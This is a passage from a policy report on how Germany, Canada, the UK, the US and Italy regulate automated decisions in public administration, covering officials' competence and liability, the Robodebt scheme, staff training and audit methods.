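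Some bound decisions still require judgment, for example when a permit depends on the "prevailing public interest", which courts can review fully but software can't readily assess. Some scholars want to read section 35a as excluding such decisions too, though Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer note that its legislative history doesn't support this reading. If only the section's wording counts, the legislator has to notice that a decision requires judgment before authorising its automation.

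German law has a separate safeguard for unusual cases. Since 2017, an authority that uses automated means has had to consider any relevant facts a person supplies that the automated procedure would miss. Under tax law, a return goes to an official if risk-management software flags it, if it is picked for a random check, or if the taxpayer requests it in a special section of the form. The general procedure act and the social welfare code don't specify how to request an official's attention, so an office could accept a letter explaining someone's circumstances but have no procedure for getting it to a person who can act on it.

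The consequences of a breach are fairly mild. According to Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, scholars tend to regard a fully automated decision without the necessary legal basis as unlawful but not void. Because section 35a is a procedural rule, a court may even disregard the breach, for example if a fee notice plainly demands the right amount. The flaw is more serious, and the decision may be void, if the decision required discretion that no person exercised.

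Support tools face few barriers in Germany and are much more common. Since 2017, for example, the Federal Office for Migration and Refugees has used language samples to help determine where refugees come from. Section 35a doesn't apply if an official makes the asylum decision, even if that official can't tell when the language analysis is likely to be wrong. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer warn that officials may accept such recommendations uncritically and stop exercising their discretion. The German rule therefore avoids the question of officials' competence for fee notices but not for asylum decisions, which require far more judgment.

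Bavaria's 2022 digital act omits both of section 35a's restrictions. Instead, authorities must regularly check their decision-making algorithms for appropriateness, objectivity and cost-effectiveness, and must offer advice and hearings in person. This gives Bavarian authorities more freedom, but they need someone who can carry out the checks.

### Canada: duties that increase with impact

Canada's federal government has applied the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* since 2019. The directive covers any technology that "assists or replaces" a decision-maker's judgment, including rule-based software. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that the directive applies even when an officer makes the final decision, so a department can't avoid it by calling its software a support tool.

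Before using a system, the department must fill in a questionnaire that assigns the system to one of four impact levels. The May 2026 version of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions on risk, worth up to 169 points. Level I covers scores up to 25% of the maximum, Level II up to 50%, Level III up to 75%, and Level IV everything above that. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department is doing to reduce the risks. If the department gets at least 80% of those points, it can deduct 15% from its risk score.

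The 2023 version of the directive attached these requirements to the levels:

| Level | Outside review | Human involvement | Staff training | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | None | Not required | None | None |
| II | At least one expert | Not required | Documentation on the system | None |
| III | At least one expert | A person makes the final decision | Documentation and courses | Head of the department |
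| IV | At least two experts | A person makes the final decision | Documentation and recurring courses, with proof of completion | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

Suppose a department wants software for a disability benefit. It begins with a program that only checks whether applications are complete. This scores 40 points, or 24%, which puts it at Level I, so the program can return incomplete forms without any official seeing them. The department then adds a check of applicants' income against tax records, which raises the score to 80 points, or 47%, and moves the system to Level II. At least one outside expert now has to review the system and staff must have documentation, but it can still decide alone.

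Next, the department adds a model that predicts fraud, and the score rises to 95 points, or 56%. This puts the system at Level III, where an official must make every final decision and the staff must complete courses. If the department also started using medical records and the score reached 130 points, or 77%, the system would be at Level IV and would need a second expert and the Treasury Board's approval.

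The deduction can lower the level again. If the department gets 62 of the 77 points for reducing risk, its 95 points for the fraud model fall to about 81, or 48%, and the system drops back to Level II. With 61 points, it stays at Level III. A single point on the questionnaire can therefore determine whether a person must review a case before the software refuses a benefit.

The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option if they don't know the answer to a question. On the risk questions, not knowing therefore lowers the score, so a department that doesn't know whether its supplier's model keeps learning may have fewer duties than one that knows it does.

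Canada's government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. According to its *Progress on AI in government*, the changes strengthen transparency, senior officials' accountability, testing and monitoring. Older systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed compliance framework for Canadian organisations. The type of outside review and the extent of human involvement still depend on the level, according to the tool's current page.

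The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of the amendments, proposed more demanding training. Everyone who develops, uses or manages a system, or makes decisions with it, would learn to use, oversee, explain or maintain it, depending on their role. Even Level I would require some training, and at Levels III and IV the training would be repeated and cover technical aspects such as machine learning. Departments would also have to record complaints and overrides and use them to find faults. The adopted text numbers some provisions differently, so its wording may differ too.

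The proposed record of overrides would be particularly useful. If officials at one office kept correcting the same type of case, the department could repair the software instead of relying on every other office to notice the fault. However, the record would not include errors that nobody had noticed.

Breaking the directive has consequences within the government. The Treasury Board can take any measure that the Financial Administration Act allows, and the directive refers to separate lists of consequences for institutions and individuals. But the directive doesn't make a decision invalid if the official had no training, so a refused applicant would have to challenge the decision under ordinary administrative law.

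Evidence of compliance is patchy. *Is This Not Enough?*, a 2026 study of Canada's visa triage system, cites a peer review of that system, so at least one such review exists. Scassa writes in *Canada's proposed AI Register* that departments are supposed to publish their impact assessments but that only some are available. In November 2025 the government released a register of more than 400 AI systems in 42 institutions (Government of Canada, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025).

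The register says little about officials' competence. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries and found that they describe the technology but obscure the discretion and training needed to operate it. Since 86% of the systems serve internal purposes, many entries probably don't concern decisions about individuals. But where a system does affect such decisions, the register generally doesn't show whether the officials using it know how it goes wrong.

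### United Kingdom: meaningful human involvement

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced its Article 22 with new provisions. Under Article 22A, in the UK GDPR's section on *Automated individual decision-making*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling.

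In most cases, failing this test no longer makes a decision unlawful. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, organisations can now rely on any lawful basis to make solely automated decisions with significant effects, if they tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter rules still apply to sensitive data.

Under the EU's guidelines, an authority whose officials lack the competence to change a decision risks breaking the law. A British authority in that position can instead accept that its decisions are fully automated and offer the safeguards, so it needs competent people only for contested decisions. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a paper for London's local authorities, says that human review should be "timely, meaningful, and competent", and that other laws may require it even when the rules on solely automated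 decisions don't apply.

Suppose HMRC repeated its Child Benefit checks today and software suspended payments before anyone had read the file. The suspensions would almost certainly be solely automated decisions with a significant effect. HMRC could still defend them under these provisions if it told claimants promptly and gave them access to somebody who could restore the payments, though eligible families would be without the money in the meantime. The person reviewing a suspension would need to know that travel data can miss a return journey.

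Guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, should make the test clearer. The law firm Stevens & Bolton reports that the ICO published an updated draft on 31 March 2026. Wiggin's *Automated decision making* says the draft clarifies key terms that the legislation leaves undefined. However, Burges Salmon's *The Data Use and Access Act 2025* notes that a minister can use regulations to change what counts as meaningful involvement, so authorities can't treat any definition as permanent.

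Organisations may also misjudge their own systems. *Recruitment rewired*, a report cited by the law firm Ropes & Gray, found that many employers believed their tools only supported decisions when in practice the tools were deciding alone. A council that made the same mistake would not offer the safeguards, because it would think its staff were already making the decisions. The ICO can take enforcement action over such a breach, and people who suffer damage can claim compensation.

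### United States: training for operators

In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies, issued memorandum M-25-21 on how those agencies use AI. The memorandum replaced a 2024 one from the previous administration and sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects on people's rights or safety. This includes AI used in this way for many decisions on federal benefits.

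Agencies must test such a system before they use it, assess its impact and monitor it afterwards. They must also arrange suitable human oversight, and people affected should have access to human review and an appeal where appropriate. Agencies must train operators to interpret the system's output and manage its risks. This training is specific to the system, unlike the general "cross-cutting skills" in Italy's Law 132. But the memorandum doesn't set a passing score for operators or require agencies to measure how many planted errors operators catch.

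An agency could keep a fraud-scoring system out of the high-impact category by arguing that the score is only one of several things its officials consider, and so not a "principal basis" for their decisions. As with the "support tool" label after SCHUFA, testing that argument would require evidence of what officials do when the score conflicts with the file.

Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to put the practices in place. If a high-impact system doesn't comply, the agency has to stop using it, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. The officer can waive a requirement if it would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical operations. Having to stop using a system is a stronger sanction than a training plan, but the agency largely enforces it against itself. The memorandum is an instruction within the government, so someone refused a benefit would probably have to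 rely on other law in court.

### What each technique costs

These countries require officials to have certain knowledge, require systems that people can understand, or limit what software may decide, and they often combine these approaches. Canada uses all three for its higher-impact systems. It requires training and an explanation of refusals, and it reserves the final decision for a person.

Requiring officials to have the relevant knowledge is the most flexible technique, because it works for support tools and for decisions that need judgment. It takes staff time, both for training and for applying it to each case. It is also hard to enforce. A department can easily prove that 200 officials attended a course, but the experiments with doctors and caseworkers suggest that many of those officials would still accept wrong outputs.

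Requiring an intelligible system makes errors easier to find and refusals easier to contest, but an authority may have to give up a more accurate model. In the earlier example, a trained model found 160 of 200 frauds. Suppose a readable rule finds only 120 and wrongly flags as many honest claimants as the model did. An authority that wants software to suspend payments automatically would have to miss another 40 frauds to be able to explain each suspension. That may be worth it, because someone who loses their income can then see what to dispute. An intelligible rule can still be a bad one, though, as England's exam grades in 2020 showed.

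Limiting automation protects people even if officials are badly trained and the software is opaque. But officials then have to do the remaining work, with their own delays and mistakes, and the legislature has to keep the list of permitted uses up to date. The limit also gives authorities a reason to keep an official in the process even when that official adds nothing.

The British approach saves authorities much of this expense by concentrating human review on contested cases. It puts more of the burden on the people affected, who have to notice the error, complain and wait. This is reasonable for a parking permit that the council can issue a day later, but much harder to justify for a benefit that pays the rent, especially if the claimant is ill or doesn't read English well.

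A court can check fairly easily whether a statute permitted automation or whether an authority can explain its formula, but finding out whether an official understood a score when they signed is much harder. This is a good reason to rely on legal limits on automation and on systems that officials can explain, where possible. But the French and German rules mostly govern software that decides alone. Most public systems only advise, so the protection still depends on what the official knows.

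## Who is responsible when an official adopts an output that nobody could check?

In Italy the public body is responsible in almost every case. A court can annul its decision, and it may have to compensate the person harmed. The official who signed usually pays only if they acted deliberately or with gross negligence. Each of these outcomes has its own legal test, so a decision can be unlawful without anyone owing compensation, and the public body may have to pay even if the official did nothing seriously wrong.

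### Is the decision valid?

A decision based on an output that nobody could check isn't automatically void. The person affected normally has 60 days to challenge it in the administrative court, and if nobody does, it stands.

If somebody sues, the outcome may depend on who has to prove what. Italy's code of administrative court procedure requires each party to produce the evidence available to it. The judge can order the administration to hand over documents, and can draw conclusions if it doesn't. In the case on teacher transfers, the Council of State also required the ministry to prove that its algorithm complied with the law. A claimant therefore has to point to a result that looks wrong or unexplained, but doesn't have to find the faulty instruction. If neither side can establish what the software did, the administration should lose.

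Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court doesn't annul a bound decision for a procedural defect if its content couldn't have been different. Suppose software refuses a permit for a shop of 300 square metres where the limit is 250. The office can measure the shop, and the refusal may survive even if nobody can explain the program, although it is disputed how far this rule can excuse missing reasons. The office has no comparable way to check a score from a trained model.

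Most judges know no more about software than officials do. An administrative judge who needs technical help can ask an independent public body to examine the question (a *verificazione*) or, if indispensable, appoint an individual expert. An expert could have tested the teachers' software by rerunning it for a few teachers whose correct postings had been worked out by hand, while the judges decided what the hiring law required. Without the input files, the expert could no more have checked the program than the union's experts could, and the court would have had to decide the case on the burden of proof.

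Courts can rely heavily on such experts. In a 2026 liability case, discussed below, the prosecutors cited settled case law that a judge who follows an expert's report needn't go through the criticisms of the parties' own experts again if the expert who wrote it has already answered them. An official who adopts an output also relies on work they couldn't redo, but usually nobody has tried to find flaws in it first.

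Some scholars want courts to review automated decisions more closely. Botto (2024), in *Decisone algoritmica, discrezionalità e sindacato del giudice amministrativo*, explores whether fuller judicial review could make up for the procedural safeguards that automation weakens, without letting judges take over the administration's policy choices. Santangeli (2024), in *Riflessioni sul controllo giudiziale del potere*, argues that the court should also examine whether the official in charge of checking had enough personal preparation to understand the system, and whether they gave reasons for following the output as well as for departing from it. He would also have the court annul a plainly illogical result, even if it follows the algorithm's criteria.

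### Does the administration pay?

Annulment only removes the decision. To get compensation, the claimant generally has to show that the decision caused a loss, and the administration must have been at fault. Italian courts tend to treat an unlawful decision as a sign of fault, but accept an excusable mistake as a defence, for example where the law was unclear. An administration that has a duty to be able to check its software has a weak defence if it argues that nobody could.

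The regional court in Trento rejected a similar excuse in 2015. According to Tomassi's *La decisione amministrativa algoritmica*, the court refused to treat a computerised procedure as a parallel administration that employees merely watch, with passive resignation or with relief at having no decisions to make. It attributed the system's answers to the administration and to the people in charge of it. The court divided responsibility for anomalies between whoever set up the system and the employee who learned of the problem in time and did nothing.

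In another 2015 case, from Bari, an office hadn't read the digital documents attached to an application. The court blamed the administration alone, because its staff could have asked a better-qualified colleague to open them with free software.

Tomassi suggests holding those who programmed a faulty system jointly liable with the administration that used it. The injured person would then not have to find out why the algorithm went wrong, which may be impossible. This seems sensible, since the administration can choose its supplier and negotiate the contract, while an applicant can do neither.

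### Does the official pay?

Article 28 of the Constitution makes officials directly liable for violating people's rights, and extends civil liability to the state. Claimants usually prefer to sue the public body, which can pay. The official may then have to answer for the body's loss before the Court of Auditors (*Corte dei conti*), which audits public spending and tries people for causing losses to public funds.

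This liability requires intent or gross negligence. *Legge 7 gennaio 2026, n. 1* (2026) redefined gross negligence as a manifest violation of the applicable law, a misreading of the facts, or asserting or denying a fact when the case file incontestably proves the opposite. To decide whether a violation was manifest, the Court considers how clear and precise the rule was and how serious and inexcusable the breach was. Relying on prevailing case law or on the opinion of a competent authority isn't gross negligence.

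Suppose software reports that an applicant meets the conditions for a benefit, but the file contains a certificate showing an income well over the limit. An official who approves the payment without reading the certificate has asserted a fact that the file disproves, and could be liable for the money. Now suppose the software gives only a low fraud score, nothing in the file contradicts it, and the claim turns out to be fraudulent. It is hard to say which fact the official misread. A prosecutor could argue that signing without a real check was itself a manifest violation of the law, but the rules on what such a check requires are neither clear nor precise, so the official would probably not be liable. The definition therefore gives officials much more reason to read the file than to ask how the score works.

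For public contracts, the Public Contracts Code has its own definition, according to ANCE's *In Gazzetta Ufficiale la legge di riforma della Corte dei conti* (2026), a note by the Italian builders' association. That definition also covers obvious failures of care and skill, and failure to make the checks normally required, as far as these could be expected of the official given their specific competence. A member of an evaluation committee who has trained on the scoring software could therefore face a stricter standard than a colleague who hasn't.

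The 2026 law also limits what an official has to pay. The maximum is 30% of the loss or twice the official's annual gross pay, whichever is lower, unless they acted deliberately or enriched themselves unlawfully. An official earning 35,000 euros who wrongly approves payments of 400,000 euros would owe at most 70,000 euros. Anyone taking on a post that involves managing public money must now have insurance against gross negligence. In serious cases the Court can also suspend an official from managing public money for six months to three years.

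The case behind the Corte dei conti's *Ordinanza n. 9/2026* (2026) shows how much the limit can matter. A hospital patient was left paraplegic after a lumbar puncture that doctors should not have performed because the patient was taking anticoagulants. The health authority paid 1.35 million euros, and a court ordered one doctor to reimburse 945,000. On appeal the doctor invoked the new limits. Thirty per cent of the loss was 405,000 euros, and the doctor put the salary limit at 170,000. The appeal judges considered the new definition of gross negligence compatible with the Constitution, but not the limit on payment, which they referred to the Constitutional Court.

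In that case, the prosecutors argued that "rules of law" should include professional guidelines and even established practice. If courts accepted this argument for software, an official who ignored a warning in the system's manual might be grossly negligent.

### Is it safer to follow the system?

Officials usually follow a machine's recommendation. Costantino explains this through *defensive administration*, in which officials who fear blame delay, ask for opinions or do what somebody else has already decided. They can use a machine's recommendation in the same way, because following it can make them feel exempt from liability, while ignoring it could lead to a claim for damages if things go wrong.

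His example is a computer that prescribes maintenance work on a piece of infrastructure. If the official does nothing and an accident follows, people will look first at the warning the official ignored. If the official orders unnecessary work, money is wasted, but there may be no way to tell that the accident wouldn't have happened without it. Even if somebody finds out, the official can point to the recommendation.

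Italy's Parliament tried to reduce this fear with a "shield" that it introduced during the pandemic and extended until the end of 2025, according to imgpress' *Scudo erariale e riforma della Corte dei Conti* (2026), an article on an Italian news site. Under the shield, officials were liable for actions only if they acted with intent, but they remained liable for grossly negligent omissions. An official was therefore safer from liability after carelessly ordering unnecessary repairs than after carelessly ignoring an alert.

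That difference has now mostly gone, but limiting liability doesn't remove officials' fear. Costantino cites Battini and Decarolis's view that officials perceive a risk mainly because they can't tell where lawful conduct ends. Battini and Decarolis would start by reducing the number of confusing rules. Officials who use software have the same problem when they don't know how much checking the law requires, and lowering the maximum payment doesn't resolve it.

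The Court of Auditors also protects public money rather than applicants. An official who wrongly pays a benefit causes a loss at once, while wrongly refusing one causes a loss only if the applicant sues and wins costs or compensation. An official worried about personal liability therefore has little reason to overrule a system that recommends refusal when the file is ambiguous, even if the law favours the applicant.

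### Liability without control

In *Liable, but Not in Control?*, Wagner (2019) uses the term *quasi-automation* for an otherwise automated process in which a person serves as a rubber stamp. The person has little influence on the result but may still be held responsible for it. Wagner's three cases are self-driving cars, border searches based on airline passenger records, and social media moderation.

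Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how the nearest human operator can take the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technological system. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of Elish's cases is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots mishandled the plane. Public accounts concentrated on the pilots' mistakes, but automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions, and they had to take over just when the sensors had failed.

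The pilots did make mistakes, and an official who never opens a file also deserves some blame. Elish's argument is strongest where the operator had no realistic chance of preventing the failure.

A competence requirement can worsen the problem by making it easier to blame officials for errors they had little chance of catching. Suppose a benefits office sends its staff on a two-day course about AI, then gives them four minutes per case and a score without reasons. They are hardly more likely than before to catch a wrong score, but after a scandal the office can produce their training certificates and ask why they missed the error. Without the course, they could at least have replied that nobody had explained the system to them.

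Training helps only if the official can use it. Wagner et al. (2025) ask what options people have, what data they see, whether they have enough time, and how much liability they bear. The EU's data protection supervisor warns in *TechDispatch 2/2025* (2025) against using a human's presence to deflect accountability for a system's decisions. An authority that can't give its reviewers time and data should at least not hold them responsible for errors they couldn't have found.

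Whether the administration has a reason to fix a lack of competence also depends on who bears the consequences. If a court annuls a decision because nobody qualified checked it, as Santangeli's approach would allow, the administration loses the case and has a reason to train or recruit people. If the same gap leads to a claim against the official, the administration can replace the official and keep the system. The 2026 law gives officials some protection, because the Court of Auditors must consider whether the administration contributed to the loss. An official who asked in writing for documentation and never got it would have a good argument that it did. "Solely responsible" in Law 132 should therefore mean that nobody can blame the AI, but it shouldn't excuse the managers who bought it.

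### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used a scheme later known as Robodebt to recover supposed overpayments of benefits. Entitlement depended on what people earned each fortnight. The scheme took annual income figures from the tax office, spread them evenly over the period of employment shown in the tax data, and compared the result with what people had reported. If people couldn't explain the difference, which often required payslips several years old, the department could raise a debt.

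Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, lost the job, and correctly reported no income for the next 13 fortnights on benefits. If the tax data showed the job as lasting all year, averaging would spread the A$26,000 across the year as A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the software would calculate an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in total, even though the person owed nothing.

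In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging didn't fit the legislation. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, found that the proposal that went to the cabinet did not indicate this. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, had been told that legislation would be needed, and the commission found that he allowed the cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why that advice had changed. Morrison rejected the finding. The commission also found that the head of Human Services did nothing of substance when she came across information about the scheme's illegality.

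Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, also noticed and took her concerns to the head of the department in 2017. The same year Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that reviewed benefit decisions, ruled that averaging couldn't by itself prove a debt. The department didn't appeal, but it kept using averaging. In 2018 an outside law firm gave the Department of Social Services draft advice that averaging was unlawful, and the department left it as a draft.

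The government conceded a test case in November 2019. In 2021 the Federal Court put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, raised against some 433,000 people. The government refunded what it had collected and agreed to pay a further A$112 million, then another A$475 million in a 2025 settlement. The main consequences for the officials were disciplinary. In 2024 the public service commissioner found that 12 current and former officials had breached the code of conduct 97 times.

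The royal commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and it placed most of the blame on ministers and senior officials rather than on the people nearest the software. But it took litigation and a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence to establish who had known what.

Italy's 2026 law might make that harder. It presumes that politicians acted in good faith when the responsible offices proposed or signed a measure and no formal opinion, internal or external, opposed it. An office trying to protect its minister would therefore have a reason to leave unfavorable legal advice in draft.

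More technical knowledge would have changed some things. Before the department sent any letters, testers could have compared a few hundred averaged debts with real payslips to measure how often the method was wrong. Their figures might have been harder to ignore than a legal opinion. But nobody needed to read code to see that casual workers don't earn the same amount every fortnight. The most important error was legal, and the software did what the department wanted.

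Taylor already knew enough to object, so a course on algorithms would have helped little. Before Robodebt, compliance officers investigated mismatches themselves and could ask employers for pay records. The scheme moved most of that work to the people who received the letters. To catch the errors, staff needed to investigate mismatches themselves again and to have the authority to stop a debt that the pay records didn't support.

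## How can an administration supply knowledge that one official lacks?

An administration can divide the knowledge among several people, as long as the official who signs can consult them before the decision is issued. Luise and Cocozza (2025), in *The process of “capacity building” in the public administration*, treat administrative capacity as a property of the whole organisation. This capacity includes staff skills, management systems, monitoring procedures and infrastructure. On this view, an office can become less competent even if its staff forget nothing, for example if it stops recording why officials corrected an output.

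Italian procedure already separates preparing a case from deciding it. In *Diritto amministrativo e data science. Appunti di intelligenza amministrativa artificiale (AAI)*, Forte cites this as one way public bodies are better prepared for data science than people assume. He accepts, however, that their officials probably lack training in it.

### Who has to know what

| Stage | What somebody has to know | Who could know it |
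|---|---|---|
| Decision to automate | How well staff decide now, and whether the law allows automation | Head of the office, experienced caseworkers, a lawyer |
| Specification | The legal rule with its exceptions, and what each data field records | Caseworkers, a lawyer and an analyst |
| Purchase | Which files and rights the office will need if something goes wrong | Procurement officer with a technical adviser |
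| Testing | The right answers to a set of difficult cases | Caseworkers, and a technician independent of the supplier |
| Daily use | The file, the law and the system's known weak points | The official who handles the case |
| Complaints | How to decide the case afresh, and when several complaints have one cause | A reviewer who didn't handle the case before |
| Audit | How often confirmed outputs are wrong, and for whom | A statistician and experienced officials from another office |

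Later stages can catch errors that earlier ones miss. For example, INPS's attendance allowance check treats a missing payment as a missing entitlement. A caseworker could point out the difference at the specification stage. If nobody does, a tester could include somebody who is entitled but unpaid among the trial cases. After that, the office depends on an official who phones the applicant, or on a reviewer who notices the third identical complaint in a month. The opposite error, a file that wrongly passes, will probably surface only in an audit, because the applicant has no reason to complain.

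Catching the problem in the specification takes one conversation. Catching it in daily use takes a phone call for every applicant affected.

Offices can easily adopt software without first deciding whether to automate. Huyskes found that administrations usually adopt a technology because a company has proposed it, and less often because of a need that arose inside the office. An office that starts with a product may never measure how often its own staff make mistakes, so it can't later tell whether the software has improved anything.

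### The Italian workforce

INPS counted over 3.7 million public employees in 2024. The most common age group is 55 to 59, and about a third of the workforce will retire within ten years, according to ANSA's *La PA invecchia in 10 anni in pensione un terzo dei dipendenti* (2025). Recruitment is lowering the average age, which fell from 49.8 in 2021 to 48.9 in 2023, according to FPA's *Lavoro pubblico 2025* (2025), which draws on State Accounting Office data. But those leaving probably include many who decided cases by hand before the software arrived, and an office needs their knowledge to write specifications and test cases.

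Costantino described officials' training in 2020 as almost exclusively legal and economic. This seems to be changing slowly, judging by job advertisements. Between January 2024 and mid-April 2025, public bodies advertised 406,793 posts on the national recruitment portal. FPA reports that 132,890 were for administrative and accounting staff, about 15 times the 8,894 for digital transformation. Some of the digital transformation staff will manage projects and may be no more able to read code than the administrative and accounting staff.

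There aren't enough specialists for every public body to have its own. More than 23,000 public bodies take part in the government's digital funding platform, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Fpa report*. The advertised digital posts would come to about two for every five of these bodies if they were spread evenly. Most of the platform's 81,000 projects probably don't involve automated decisions, but small municipalities that do automate will have to share experts.

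### What current training covers

A ministerial directive of January 2025 requires 40 hours of training a year for public employees, on subjects that include leadership and digital skills. Pedone (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale e formazione dei dipendenti pubblici*, reports that 63.6% of public employees had attended a course in the previous 12 months. Among the under-50s, 27.9% took part in professional courses, compared with 17.2% of older staff. The two groups took part in compulsory courses at nearly equal rates, so an office that wants its most experienced caseworkers to learn about a new system should probably make the course compulsory.

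The best figures on AI training come from *Indagine sulla conoscenza e l'uso dell'Intelligenza Artificiale del personale della PA*, a survey by the Dipartimento della Funzione Pubblica, the government department responsible for the civil service. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 8,114 public employees answered it. They volunteered, and the department promoted the survey through webinars on AI, so they are probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. Half (50.4%) had taken an AI course in the past year, and 72.4% of those had used Syllabus, the department's online platform.

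Of the people who had taken a course, 75.5% said they could better recognise when AI tools were useful, and 70.9% felt less anxious about using them. Only 43.5% said the training had helped them develop a critical sense of how the systems work, and 34.1% said it had helped them work with colleagues who had different skills. These self-assessments are a poor guide to whether people can find errors. Even so, the two weakest results are for the abilities an office most needs if its staff are to share knowledge.

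The survey also found that 40% of respondents used generative AI at work and two thirds of those users relied mainly on free online versions. Nobody in the office specifies, tests or audits a chatbot that an official opens in a browser. Over half of respondents (52.2%) said their organisation had no guidelines on generative AI, and another 36.8% didn't know whether it had any.

The courses are mostly general. The 12-hour course on decision systems at the national school of administration (SNA) covered the principles of AI, ethics, security and law, and ended with four hours of example projects presented by an industry association. SNA's *Sistemi decisionali e AI* (2025) lists a fee of 120 euros for public employees not entitled to a free place. Sending 20 such employees would cost 2,400 euros in fees and take 240 hours of work. At the average public salary of 35,350 euros and 1,600 hours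 a year, those hours would cost about 5,300 euros.

Other courses follow the stages more closely. SNA's *Progettare con l'intelligenza artificiale* (2026) includes the requirements for public information systems, which is useful to people who write specifications. SNA's *Intelligenza Artificiale e Contratti Pubblici* (2026) opens with two hours on topics including how a model works and why its limits call for human judgment. For managers, the advanced Syllabus course in the Dipartimento della Funzione Pubblica's *La trasformazione parte dall'IA* focuses on strategy and governance. But a national course can't teach officials where their own office's system goes wrong, so the office has to teach them that itself, using the complaints it receives and its own test results.

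FBK's *CAPIRE* (2026), a free basic course from a research foundation in Trento, may produce better evidence. It ran twice in autumn 2026, with eight one-hour sessions each time. FBK drew lots to decide who attended which edition so that researchers could measure the course's effect, using people waiting for the later edition as a possible comparison group. Researchers will learn most about checking if they test whether participants notice wrong outputs, as well as asking how confident they feel.

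### Building in-house or buying

An administration that builds its own software employs people who can answer an official's questions and change the code. Marchetti cites *Government by Algorithm*, a 2020 report on US federal agencies. About 45% of the agencies used AI, and they had developed 84 of their 157 systems in-house. The agencies feared that private firms would build tools that didn't fit public needs. Those short of money could also borrow expertise from other administrations or non-commercial partners.

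These figures on who built the systems are now old and don't compare how well the systems worked, but they do show that large agencies could build AI themselves. A team of four at the average Italian public salary would cost about 141,000 euros a year before employer contributions, and good specialists would probably cost more. That expense would be justifiable for INPS but not for a town of 5,000 people.

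Administrations can share a team to spread the cost, but setting one up takes time. In 2021 the Italian government promised to create a publicly owned company, 3-i, to pool the IT skills of INPS, INAIL and the statistics institute. Three years later it still wasn't operating, according to Huyskes. She also warns that administrations can become too dependent on an outside company even if the state owns it.

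Employing a system's developer doesn't guarantee control over it either. A police inspector in Naples developed XLAW, a machine-learning system that predicts where crimes will occur, and at least nine police headquarters adopted it. Costantino reports that the inspector held exclusive rights to the source code and lent the software to the Interior Ministry free of charge. The police employed someone who understood the system, but they had no right to examine the code if the inspector left.

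### Contracts and help from the supplier

When an administration buys a system, the contract determines what its staff can find out later. Besides the source code and documentation that the Public Contracts Code requires, the contract should cover the input and output files, which the union's experts lacked in the teachers' case. It should let the office run its own test cases, and require the supplier to record every change and report error rates for different groups of people. The office also needs the right to show all this material to an independent expert and to keep it after the contract ends.

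Suppliers will charge for this, and some may refuse. The evidence that such clauses help comes mainly from disputes in which they were missing. In 2022 Italy's education ministry gave the non-profit Privacy Network full documentation of an algorithm, including the code. Huyskes calls this disclosure unprecedented in Italy, but reports of errors in teachers' assignments continued. The documents let outsiders look for faults, but someone in the ministry still had to look for them and correct them.

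Marchetti proposes that the supplier keep helping while the system is in use. This could work through a named contact and a deadline. An official who doubts an output would send the case number, and the supplier would reply within a set time, such as five days, with the data the software used, the rule it applied and the version that was running. The administration's own technician would then test that explanation on a few cases with known answers. A fixed annual fee seems better than a charge per question, because an office that pays for each question will ask fewer of them.

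Huyskes describes another problem with relying permanently on the supplier, a circle in which administrations outsource, stop investing in their own skills, and then have to outsource the monitoring as well. Luise and Cocozza distinguish building capacity from technical assistance, in which specialists solve a particular problem and leave. An outside expert can test a new system once, but the office will need someone again after the next update.

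Spending on administrative capacity doesn't guarantee it. Italy's 2014–2020 programme for governance and institutional capacity mobilised about 800 million euros for purposes much wider than AI. In 2019 the Council of the EU still found that inadequate public-sector skills limited Italy's ability to assess, select and manage investment projects.

### Mixed teams

Large organisations divide data work among several roles. Costantino lists separate roles for defining what the data must be able to do, running the systems, setting quality standards and checking that people follow them. An administration that hires one data expert may therefore still lack the knowledge needed for the other roles.

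In a mixed team, a caseworker, a lawyer and a programmer go through real cases together. The caseworker describes an applicant who doesn't fit the form, the lawyer says what the law requires, and the programmer shows what the software would do. If they spend two days on 30 difficult cases, the office pays for six working days. The method is cheap, but it can leave gaps between what the three specialists know if each simply trusts the other two. The team should therefore write down the expected answer before running the software.

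Forte proposes legal "sandboxes", controlled trials in which an administration tests AI and trains the officials who will have to evaluate and correct it. This is sensible because officials can learn how a system fails before its failures affect anyone. But the case for mixed teams and sandboxes rests mostly on reasoning from past failures. A controlled comparison of offices with and without them would be more convincing.

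### Planted errors and sample audits

An office can plant errors to measure what its staff miss. Suppose it puts 40 wrong outputs among ordinary files, with a safeguard that stops them from taking effect. Twenty contradict a document in the file, and officials catch 15 of these. Only someone who knows that the system reads an outdated archive can recognise the other 20, and officials catch one. The breakdown is more useful than the overall detection rate of 40%, because it shows that the staff read files well but don't know about the archive. The office should tell them about the archive or, better, update it.

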